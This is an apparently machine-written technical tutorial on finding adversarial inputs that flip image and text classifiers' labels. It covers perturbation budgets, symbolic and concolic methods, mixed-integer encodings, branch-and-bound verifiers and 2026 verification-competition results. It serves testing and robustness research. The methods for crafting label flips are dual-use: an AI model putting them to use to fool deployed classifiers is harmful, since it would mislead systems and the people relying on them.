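# Generating adversarial test inputs for image and text classifiers by search and symbolic analysis

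## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and the vocabulary of testing

An adversarial test input is an image or a text, usually a slightly changed copy of an existing one, that a classifier labels differently although the correct label has not changed. Testers want such inputs because they show where a classifier fails before anyone relies on it. Test input generators, the programs that produce them, use two kinds of method. Symbolic methods write the classifier, or one path through it, as a set of constraints and solve them. Search-based methods try changed inputs, guided by a score that improves as the classifier gets closer to changing its label. Both build on techniques that software engineers have developed for ordinary programs since the 1970s.

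### From pixels and words to a class

A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "bus" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, which work only on numbers. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image has three values per pixel, so it enters the network as 786,432 numbers, which developers commonly scale to between 0 and 1.

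The numbers then pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, set out, multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum u through an activation function. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

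ReLU(u) = u if u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

A ReLU neuron outputs its sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so a sum of 1 gives 1 and a sum of −2 gives 0. The neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for that input. As long as the pattern stays the same, each output of a ReLU network is a linear formula in the inputs, and that formula can change only when a neuron switches on or off.

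The last layer produces one number per class. A softmax function usually turns these numbers into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest confidence. Softmax keeps the order of the numbers, so the chosen class would be the same without it.

Unlike images, text must first be converted into numbers. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the common ways of doing this. One-hot encoding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Word2vec learns a much shorter vector for each word from raw text, so that the vector's location reflects some of the word's meaning. Newer models usually split words into smaller pieces and give each piece a vector. After this step, the layers work as they do for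 images.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one score are enough to show most of what generators do. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- s = h1 − 3·h2 − 0.1

The class is A if s is positive and B otherwise. One score is enough for two classes because s can be read as the score of A minus the score of B, so checking its sign is the same as picking the class with the higher score.

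Take the input (0.6, 0.3) as the seed, meaning the existing input, with a known label, from which a generator starts. Its label is A. The network agrees, and at the nearby point (0.69, 0.39) it does not:

| Input | x1 − x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.2 | A |
| (0.69, 0.39) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.3 − 0.24 − 0.1 = −0.04 | B |

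The change from A to B is a label flip, meaning the classifier predicts a different class than it did on the seed. The activation pattern also changed, because the second neuron is off at the seed and on at the new point. The first neuron is on at both points.

### Adversarial inputs and how far they may stray

Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example relative to an input that the network and a human classify the same way. A second input is an adversarial example if it lies within a fixed distance of the first, the human still gives it the same class, and the network gives it a different one. They keep the word "adversarial" for historical reasons and note that the definition does not require an adversary.

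Research on adversarial inputs predates deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to two groups who in 2004 found such inputs for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues showed how to compute them by optimization. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network give it a chosen wrong class.

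People were surprised by how small the changes were. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the human eye could not tell the changed images from the originals, according to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They were also surprised that the same changed image often fooled classifiers with a different architecture, or ones trained on different images. Simple linear classifiers have the same problem, although many readers took it for a flaw of deep networks in particular.

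The perturbation budget limits how far a test may differ from its seed. Two common measures are the L0 distance, which is the number of input values that changed, and the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one value. A third, L2, is straight-line distance. From (0.6, 0.3) to (0.69, 0.39), the L0 distance is 2 and the L∞ distance is 0.09, so any L∞ budget of 0.09 or more admits the new point. Under a one-pixel L0 budget, a generator can turn one pixel from black to white but can't change any others, whereas under an L∞ budget of 0.03 it can shift every pixel by a barely visible amount.

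Neither measure transfers well to text. Changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 still gives an image, but moving a word vector by 0.01 almost never gives the vector of another word. Generators for text therefore replace, insert or misspell characters, words or sentences. They usually limit the number of replaced words, but Wang and colleagues point out that two replacements with the same L0 distance can differ completely in effect, with one keeping the meaning and the other reversing it. In their example, replacing the single word "I" with "Excellent" changed a commercial sentiment classifier's answer from negative to positive, but the number of replaced words doesn't show whether the text still reads as negative. Many generators therefore add a condition on meaning, such as a minimum cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors.

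### The missing expected answer

An ordinary test case consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. Testers call the source of the expected output a test oracle. For a photograph from a labelled collection, the label a person gave it, such as "cat", serves as the oracle, but a generated photograph has no label of its own.

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes much of the difficulty of testing to randomness, since a learning system's outputs for the same input can change over time. This seems a minor problem for a classifier that has finished training. The main problem is that testers need the correct label for each generated image, and, as Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) explain in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who had a procedure for correctly labelling every image would have no need to train a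 classifier. People could label the images by hand, but Dunn and colleagues consider this too expensive to do routinely.

The standard solution is to reuse the label of an existing input. A generator starts from a seed, changes it within a budget, and assumes that the seed's label still holds. If the classifier now predicts a different label, the test counts as a failure. Huang and colleagues state this rule as the test oracle for robustness, under which a test is acceptable if it lies within a set distance of some correctly labelled input. This replaces the human judgement in the definition of an adversarial example with a distance.

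A label flip is therefore not always an error. The arithmetic proves that the label flips at (0.69, 0.39), but whether B is a mistake there depends on the point's correct label, which no computation on the network can supply. If we assume that a shift of 0.09 doesn't change the correct label, the point is an adversarial input. Without that assumption, the network may be right. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) makes the same reservation about its own method, which counts an input as adversarial once it changes the model's decision, even if the new decision might make perfect sense to a human. It also matters that the classifier was right on the seed, because a flip away from a wrong prediction can land on the correct class.

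The seed's label may no longer fit the generated image, either because the image has become unrecognizable or because it clearly shows something else, as when a few added strokes turn a handwritten 4 into a good 9. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if people can confidently assign it one of the task's classes. The 9 is valid by this definition, but it lacks label preservation, which requires that people still give the generated input its seed's label. The classifier's output does not reveal either problem, since a classifier of animal pictures will label even a picture of a car as an animal. Riccio and Tonella found that generators do not always preserve labels, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports large differences across generators and datasets.

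Tight budgets make the assumption safer, but tests that stay within a small distance of their seeds can reveal only that a classifier reacts to small changes. Dunn and colleagues deliberately built faults of another kind into classifiers, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy, and the existing methods did not find them.

Another option is to do without a label and run several independently built systems on the same input, treating disagreement as a sign of error. Testers call this a pseudo-oracle. It requires several runs per test and misses any error that all the systems share.

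### Testers, attackers and what they can see

Many researchers call any attempt to produce a label flip an "attack", whoever makes it. The term "attack success rate" follows this usage and means roughly the share of attempted seeds for which a generator finds a flip within its budget. An attacker needs one input that works against a system in use, whereas a tester wants to find failures beforehand, preferably many different ones that could occur in practice. Some testing tools are therefore designed to meet a second goal besides finding flips, such as increasing neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test in a suite activates.

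Riccio and Tonella conclude that tools which alter individual pixels suit security testing better than functional testing, because little other than a broken camera would produce such images in the field. Real attackers may not alter individual pixels either. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which required no optimization.

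Testers and attackers also tend to differ in how much of the model they can inspect. Brendel and colleagues sorted methods by the information they use, and three levels of access have stayed in use:

- With white-box access the generator can read the weights and the value of every neuron. It can also compute gradients, the rates at which a score changes with each input value.
- With score-based access it receives only the output scores.
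- With hard-label access, which Brendel and colleagues call decision-based, it receives only the predicted class.

Suppose a generator lowers x1 from 0.6 to 0.5 on the small network and leaves x2 at 0.3, so that s drops from 0.2 to 0.1. A score-based generator receives the lower score and can infer that this change moves the input towards B. A hard-label generator receives "A" both times. A generator with white-box access could have calculated the effect from the weights without trying the input.

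Each run of the classifier on a candidate input is a query, and without white-box access, most of the effort goes into queries. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Riccio and Tonella, like NIST, use the common term "black-box" both for tools that read output scores and for tools that read only labels, so the term does not distinguish between the two lower levels of access.

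Developers testing their own model normally have white-box access, while an outsider who reaches it through a web service often sees only the labels it outputs. Requiring white-box access is therefore less of a limitation for a testing method than for an attack.

### Symbolic execution, concolic testing and search

The two families of generators are easiest to understand through a simple numerical program. The program takes a whole number x, computes y = 2x, and enters a special branch if y equals 12. The task is to find an input that reaches that branch. Random guessing is impractical when x is a four-byte integer, which can take 2³² values.

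Symbolic execution runs the program with x left as an unknown. At the if-statement the analysis splits in two, with one copy continuing under the condition 2x = 12 and the other under 2x ≠ 12. The conjunction of the conditions along a path is called the path constraint, and any input that satisfies it will follow that path. An SMT solver, which works on logical and arithmetic formulas, then finds values that satisfy the constraint or proves that none exist. For 2x = 12 it returns x = 6. Bailey and Nicholas (2025) use this program as an example in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, and they date the idea to the 1970s and its practical use to the arrival of good solvers.

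The number of paths is a problem because each additional if-statement can double it, so n if-statements can give 2ⁿ paths. Neural networks have the same problem because a ReLU is an if-statement that outputs 0 if the sum is negative. The small network has two ReLU neurons and therefore four activation patterns, while a network with a thousand ReLU neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") follows one path at a time, running the program on an actual input while keeping a symbolic record of the branch conditions. *Zorya* (2025), a tool for Go programs, works this way. If the example starts with x = 4, then y is 8, the program skips the special branch, and the recorded condition is 2x ≠ 12. Concolic testing then negates that condition, gives 2x = 12 to the solver, and runs the program again on the solution, x = 6. In a longer program, it keeps the earlier conditions,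 negates a later one, and repeats the procedure for as many paths as time allows.

The second run matters because a computed input may not take the predicted path. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) report in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that this happened with over 60% of the inputs computed by one well-known tool. One cause is imprecise modelling of floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks rely on.

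Search needs no solver. It replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number, the branch distance, that measures how far an input is from satisfying the condition. In *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) give the example of the condition x = 42, whose distance is |x − 42|. For the condition y = 12, where y = 2x, the distance is |2x − 12|, which is 4 at x = 4, 2 at x = 5 and 0 at x = 6. An algorithm that makes small random changes and keeps the improvements will therefore reach x = 6. Inequalities work similarly. For the condition x ≥ 100 and an input of 42, *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) gives the distance as 100 − 42 plus a positive constant. Myra Cohen traces the search approach to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976, which makes it as old as the symbolic approach.

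How well search works depends on the shape of the score, which Sahin and colleagues compare to a landscape. Search works well on a smooth slope, but it gets stuck in small dips on rugged ground. On a plateau, neighbouring inputs all have the same score, so the score gives no direction for the search. The small network's s provides a usable slope wherever it changes with the inputs. Under hard-label access, the same network produces a plateau because every input of class A gets the same score as the seed.

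## Writing the classifier as constraints and solving for a flip

With white-box access, a tester can write a ReLU network as equations and inequalities and give them to a solver, together with the perturbation budget and the condition that the label flips. Any solution is a candidate test. If the solver finishes without finding one, it has proved that no perturbation within the budget flips the label, which search cannot do. Solving can take a long time because each neuron can double the number of cases.

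### One linear program per activation pattern

The small network from the previous section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and s = h1 − 3·h2 − 0.1. At the seed (0.6, 0.3), h1 is on and h2 is off. As long as that stays true, h1 equals x1 − x2, h2 equals 0, and the score is

s = x1 − x2 − 0.1.

The pattern holds wherever x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0, so its borders are linear too. In deeper networks too, a neuron that is on passes its sum along unchanged and one that is off passes along 0. With the pattern fixed, the first layer's outputs are therefore linear in the inputs, as are the next layer's sums, and so on up to the class scores. Each neuron contributes one inequality, which requires its sum to be at least 0 if the neuron is on and at most 0 if it is off.

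Finding the nearest flip within a pattern is therefore a linear program: minimize a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Solvers handle very large programs of this kind routinely. For the L∞ distance, the quantity to minimize is an extra variable ε:

- −ε ≤ x1 − 0.6 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 − 0.3 ≤ ε (the budget)
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (legal inputs)
- x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0 (the pattern)
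- x1 − x2 − 0.1 ≤ 0 (class B)

The score s is 0.2 at the seed. Decreasing x1 and increasing x2 by ε each lowers s the most, by 2ε. The smallest ε that flips the class is therefore 0.1, which gives the point (0.5, 0.4), where s is exactly 0 and the class is B.

With h2 switched on, the formula changes to

s = x1 − x2 − 3(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.1 = 2.9 − 2·x1 − 4·x2.

Now raising either input lowers the score, and raising both by ε lowers it by 6ε. The formula doesn't apply at the seed, but it would give 0.5 there, so ε has to be 0.5/6 = 1/12, or about 0.083. The solution is roughly (0.683, 0.383). Its coordinates add up to more than 1, so h2 is on, as assumed.

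The two remaining patterns have h1 off:

| h1 | h2 | Score within the pattern | Smallest L∞ change | Nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 − x2 − 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.4) |
| on | on | 2.9 − 2·x1 − 4·x2 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | (0.683, 0.383) |
| off | off | −0.1 | 0.15 | (0.45, 0.45) |
| off | on | 2.9 − 3·x1 − 3·x2 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Every input belongs to at least one of these patterns, so 1/12 is the smallest change that flips the label anywhere. A tool that looked only at the seed's own pattern would report 0.1, because the nearest flip lies across the switching point of h2. (The same kind of linear program can also look for inputs that switch on a chosen neuron, which is how some coverage tools use it.)

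### One binary variable per neuron

Four linear programs are no trouble, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are out of the question. Mixed-integer programming puts all the patterns into one problem by adding variables that can only be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used the following encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Suppose a neuron's sum u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Then h = ReLU(u) is equivalent to

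- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ u
- h ≤ U·a
- h ≤ u − L·(1 − a)

where a is 0 or 1. If a is 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ u, and together with h ≥ u it forces h = u. If a is 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and u can't be positive. The variable a is simply the neuron's entry in the activation pattern.

The encoding needs values for L and U, and tight bounds save a lot of computation. In the small network with an L∞ budget of 0.08, x1 lies between 0.52 and 0.68 and x2 between 0.22 and 0.38. Then x1 − x2 lies between 0.14 and 0.46, so h1 is on for every input in the budget and needs no binary variable. The sum behind h2 lies between −0.26 and 0.06, so h2 could be on or off and still needs one. A smaller budget narrows these ranges and determines the state of more neurons. Ruling out binary variables this way is the main reason anyone can analyse a large network, and it is also why the answers tend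 to concern small budgets.

### Splitting cases only where bounds fail

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first well-known solver built for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex treats a neuron's sum and its output as two separate variables and starts by satisfying only the linear constraints, so a neuron may temporarily have a sum of −2 and an output of 1. It then repairs such violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only if it has to repair the same neuron repeatedly, so many neurons never need a split. Its 2019 successor, Marabou, is also an SMT solver specialized for networks, but it handles more kinds of layers and can divide the input region among parallel workers.

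Today's fastest tools spend most of their effort on bounds. For the small network and the budget of 0.08, the question is whether s can drop to 0 or below. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, takes the worst value of each neuron separately. The lowest h1 is 0.14 and the highest h2 is 0.06, which gives

s ≥ 0.14 − 3·0.06 − 0.1 = −0.14.

The bound is negative, so it doesn't show whether a flip exists. It is also loose, because h1 is lowest at one corner of the box and h2 is highest at another.

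Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. Over the range from −0.26 to 0.06, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so h2 ≤ 0.1875·(x1 + x2 − 0.74). Substituting this line for h2 gives

s ≥ 0.4375·x1 − 1.5625·x2 + 0.31625,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side in the box, at (0.52, 0.38), is −0.05. That's closer, but still inconclusive, so the tool splits on h2:

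- With h2 off, s = x1 − x2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.04 in the box.
- With h2 on, s = 2.9 − 2·x1 − 4·x2, which is at least 0.02.

Both bounds are positive, so the budget of 0.08 contains no flip. This procedure, called branch and bound, drops a case as soon as its bound excludes a flip and otherwise splits it further. At a budget of 0.09, the case with h2 off still has a positive bound and is dropped, but the case with h2 on reaches −0.04 at (0.69, 0.39), the flip from the previous section. The smallest budget that allows a flip is therefore between 0.08 and 0.09. Huang and colleagues call such a pair of converging lower and upper bounds an anytime guarantee, because a user can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

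The strongest current tool, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors for many cases at once. Its team describes it in the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A line below the ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1 and still be valid, and the α part tunes such choices by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part includes the conditions of a split (here, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 or x1 + x2 ≥ 1) in the bound calculation. Other components add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states, and for small networks the tool can fall back on the mixed-integer encoding. A rival tool, NeuralSAT, borrows a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids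 that combination from then on.

### Counterexample, proof or timeout

These tools, called verifiers, can return a counterexample, prove that the budget contains none, or run out of time. For a tester, the counterexample is the adversarial input. After a timeout, the tester has learned nothing about the input being tested. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct counterexample or proof, 0 for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer.

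The proof shows only that the small network has no flip within the budget of 0.08 around (0.6, 0.3). A flip could still exist at a distance of 0.09, or near a different seed.

A counterexample from the solver has to be run through the real model before it counts as a test. Solvers reason about exact real numbers or accept small violations of the constraints, whereas the deployed classifier uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every step. At the exact solution above, (0.6 + 1/12, 0.3 + 1/12), the score is 0, but a computer can't store those coordinates exactly, and an error in the last digit is enough to make the score slightly positive and the class A again. A tester can ask for a margin, say s ≤ −0.006, which raises the required change by only 0.001, but the input still has to be checked on the real model.

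*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another, purely because of rounding. For 2026 the organizers tightened the check. They ran every submitted input in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and required the input to lie inside the original budget with no tolerance, because otherwise one tool could correctly prove that no flip exists within the budget while another correctly returned one from just outside it. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use that input to rule a rival tool's claimed proof wrong.

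Rounding also affects proofs, since a theorem about real arithmetic may not hold for a program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Some tools account for this. PyRAT's team says its bounds remain correct under floating-point arithmetic when the tool runs on an ordinary processor.

### Giving up the proof

A tester who only needs a flip can use methods that take less computation. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) searches only within the seed's activation pattern. Its tool, DeepCheck, runs the seed, records which branch each ReLU's if-statement took, and obtains each class score as a linear formula with one coefficient per pixel. Pixels with large coefficients matter most for the decision, so they are the natural candidates to change.

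For a one-pixel flip, DeepCheck leaves one pixel unknown and keeps the rest as they are. All the conditions then become inequalities in a single unknown, and the solution, if there is one, is a range of grey values. DeepCheck's test images come from MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, so each image needs only 784 of these small problems. Each image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so for two-pixel flips it helps to start with the pixels that rank highest.

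In the small network, if only x1 may change, the score inside the seed's pattern is x1 − 0.4, and lowering x1 to 0.4 flips the label. If only x2 may change, the pattern ends at x2 = 0.4, where the score is still 0.1, so the analysis finds no flip. But the full network does flip at x2 = 0.425, a change of only 0.125, compared with 0.2 for x1. Finding no flip in one pattern therefore doesn't show that there is none within the budget. Concolic testing also explores paths next to the seed's.

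Another option is to keep the whole network but accept a local solution. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, studied networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, which have no on and off states to enumerate. They looked for the smallest change to an MNIST image, measured by L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels), that gives a chosen wrong digit a confidence of at least 60%. The 60% threshold also protects against rounding errors, which are too small to flip an input that far past the boundary back to its original class.

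Solving time depended on how much of the network's internal structure the formulation exposed to the solver. The obvious formulation makes every neuron a variable with its own equation. With 5 million weights, solving this took 11,536 seconds, more than three hours, and with 18 million it did not finish within the five-hour limit. Parker and colleagues instead treated the network as a single function. The solver uses the function's value and its first and second derivatives at a point, which a graphics processor computes. This took 5 seconds for the network with 5 million weights and 3 seconds for one with 274 million.

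The method only finds an input that no small adjustment can improve, which may not be the flip with the smallest total change. On the network with 5 million weights, the slow formulation ended at a total change of 6.1 and the fast one at 5.9, so at least one of the two was not the smallest. If the solver finds no flip, one may still exist. In that respect the method is closer to a very good gradient search than to a verifier, although it handles constraints such as the confidence threshold exactly as the tester states them.

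### How far verifiers have come

In 2018, Huang and colleagues judged that verification either worked on small networks or gave approximate answers. The usual test at the time was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. Solving one of its problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

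Eleven teams entered in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had solved 2,575 in 2025, but the organizers have since added benchmarks, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

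The totals hide large differences between benchmarks. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on six sets of image classifiers and one of text classifiers:

| Benchmark | Network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million weights | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million weights | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
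| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 weights | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | seven-layer convolutional networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million weights, mostly +1 or −1 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| safeNLP (text) | about 4,000 weights | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its problems are to solve. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG16, a classifier of full-size photographs and by far the largest network here, but failed on more than a third of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons stay either on or off. The transformers also contain operations that are much harder to bound than a ReLU.

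These shares are also not success rates on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that a basic bound could already prove safe. For the transformers, they also removed images on which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts had found a flip, so the zero in the counterexample column was almost guaranteed. The certified-training benchmark gives a better idea because it included a run without such filtering. In that run, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of six networks trained to make proofs easier. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%, but on 14% for one network. Such training lowers accuracy. The network with the highest share of proofs classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for 66% the tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per value flips the label.

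SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entrant, is the most informative one for someone who wants tests rather than proofs. It runs a standard gradient search for a flip and then tries a basic bound, without any case splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. The two tied at 33 on CIFAR-100 and differed most on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from gradient search on purpose. α,β-CROWN found 45 there and SuperSimple found none. So most of the flips in this competition didn't need a solver. Solvers are worth using for rare, well-hidden flips and for inputs where a tester would otherwise never know when to stop searching.

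More than half of the winner's counterexamples, 662 of 1,182, came from the tiny text networks of safeNLP.

A submitted counterexample is easy to check, but a tool that reports "no flip exists" does not yet have to submit a proof that others can verify, so the organizers can catch a false claim only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be an advance, but ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark contains almost no known flips that could expose a mistake. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Until tools provide them, I would trust a reported proof more when several independent tools agree on the result.

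### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that the underlying problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for every instance would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Checking is easy because, once the right activation pattern is known, only a linear program is left to solve.

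The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which translates random 3-SAT formulas into networks, illustrates why the problem is hard. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. For the example clause, a neuron can compute ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Subtracting the values of all these clause neurons from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable penalize values between 0 and 1. A formula with v variables and c clauses thus becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and finding an input that produces the required output solves the formula.

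NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the worst cases must be. Estimates of that often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, in work released on October 26, 2026. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported, but the result that verification is NP-complete still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis.

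The refutation doesn't by itself make verifiers faster. Verifiers don't translate networks into 3-SAT, and doing so would mean expressing every weight and addition in bits, which multiplies the number of variables. A better worst-case running time also may not help on the instances people care about, where good bounds already eliminate most of the cases.

### Bounding all the synonyms at once

For text, the budget is usually a list of permitted replacements. If a review has twenty words and each has eight acceptable synonyms, every position has nine options, including the original word, and there are 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible texts. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take about 385,000 years.

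If the classifier added up one number per word, a tester could find the worst text by picking the worst option at each position, which means looking at only 9 × 20 = 180 numbers. Networks combine words in more complicated ways, but bounds can still treat the options at each position separately. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) drew the smallest box around the vectors of each word and its permitted substitutes, then passed the boxes through the network by interval arithmetic, as in the −0.14 calculation above. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, none of the 9²⁰ texts flips the label.

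The bounds are loose for networks that weren't trained to keep them tight. Suppose that "film" has the vector (0.2, 0.8) and "movie" has (0.6, 0.4), and that a neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), like h2. Its output is 0 for both words. But the smallest box around them also contains the corner (0.6, 0.8), where the output is 0.4, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.4. Every layer adds slack of this kind. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the worst-case bound low. On film reviews, those models were 75% accurate under adversarially chosen word substitutions, compared with 12% for normally trained models and 41% for models whose training data included texts with random substitutions.

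Most current text classifiers are transformers, which need additional bounds. Their attention mechanism determines how much each word's representation draws on every other word. It multiplies a query by a key, both of which depend on the input, and converts the resulting scores into weights with a softmax. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives linear bounds for both the multiplication and the softmax.

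If q is at least q₀ and k is at least k₀, then (q − q₀)(k − k₀) can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives q·k ≥ q₀·k + k₀·q − q₀·k₀, a lower bound on the product that is linear in q and k. Similar inequalities bound the product from above. If q lies between 1 and 2 and k between 3 and 4, the lower bound is k + 3q − 3, which is exact at (1, 3) but gives 7 instead of 8 at (2, 4).

The softmax loosens the bounds in a different way. With two words whose attention scores each lie between 0 and 1, either word's weight can be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. Bounds that treat the weights separately must allow both to be 0.73 at once, although real weights add up to 1. Linear bounds reduce this error, and Shi and colleagues obtained much tighter results with them than with plain intervals, but they worked with small transformers and changed only one or two words at a time. The vision transformers in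 the competition contain the same operations, and their designers had to make them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed on them.

### A counterexample that no sentence matches

A tester can use a solver's answer for an image almost unchanged, but almost all the points in a box of word vectors correspond to no word. If the solver returns (0.6, 0.8) in the example above, that vector flips the classifier's output but doesn't correspond to any text a tester could type in. *NLP Verification: Towards a General Methodology for Certifying Robustness* (Casadio et al., 2024) calls this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap.

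This matters for interpreting the safeNLP results. Its two networks classify whole sentences. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries to chatbots. The proposers took a sentence and generated variants by changing characters, changing words, and paraphrasing the whole sentence with a language model. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into vectors, and the smallest 30-dimensional box around them became the region to verify. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 boxes within the limit of 20 seconds per box and found flips in 662.

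The 662 counterexamples are lists of 30 numbers. The verified network begins after Sentence-BERT, and the constraints don't require that any sentence produce those numbers, so the counterexamples may correspond to far fewer failing sentences, or to none. This gap between numbers and sentences also weakens the 418 proofs. A box drawn around known paraphrases may not contain the next paraphrase a user writes, and it may contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the proved label would be wrong. Casadio and colleagues recommend measuring that second problem and reporting it along with the share of proofs.

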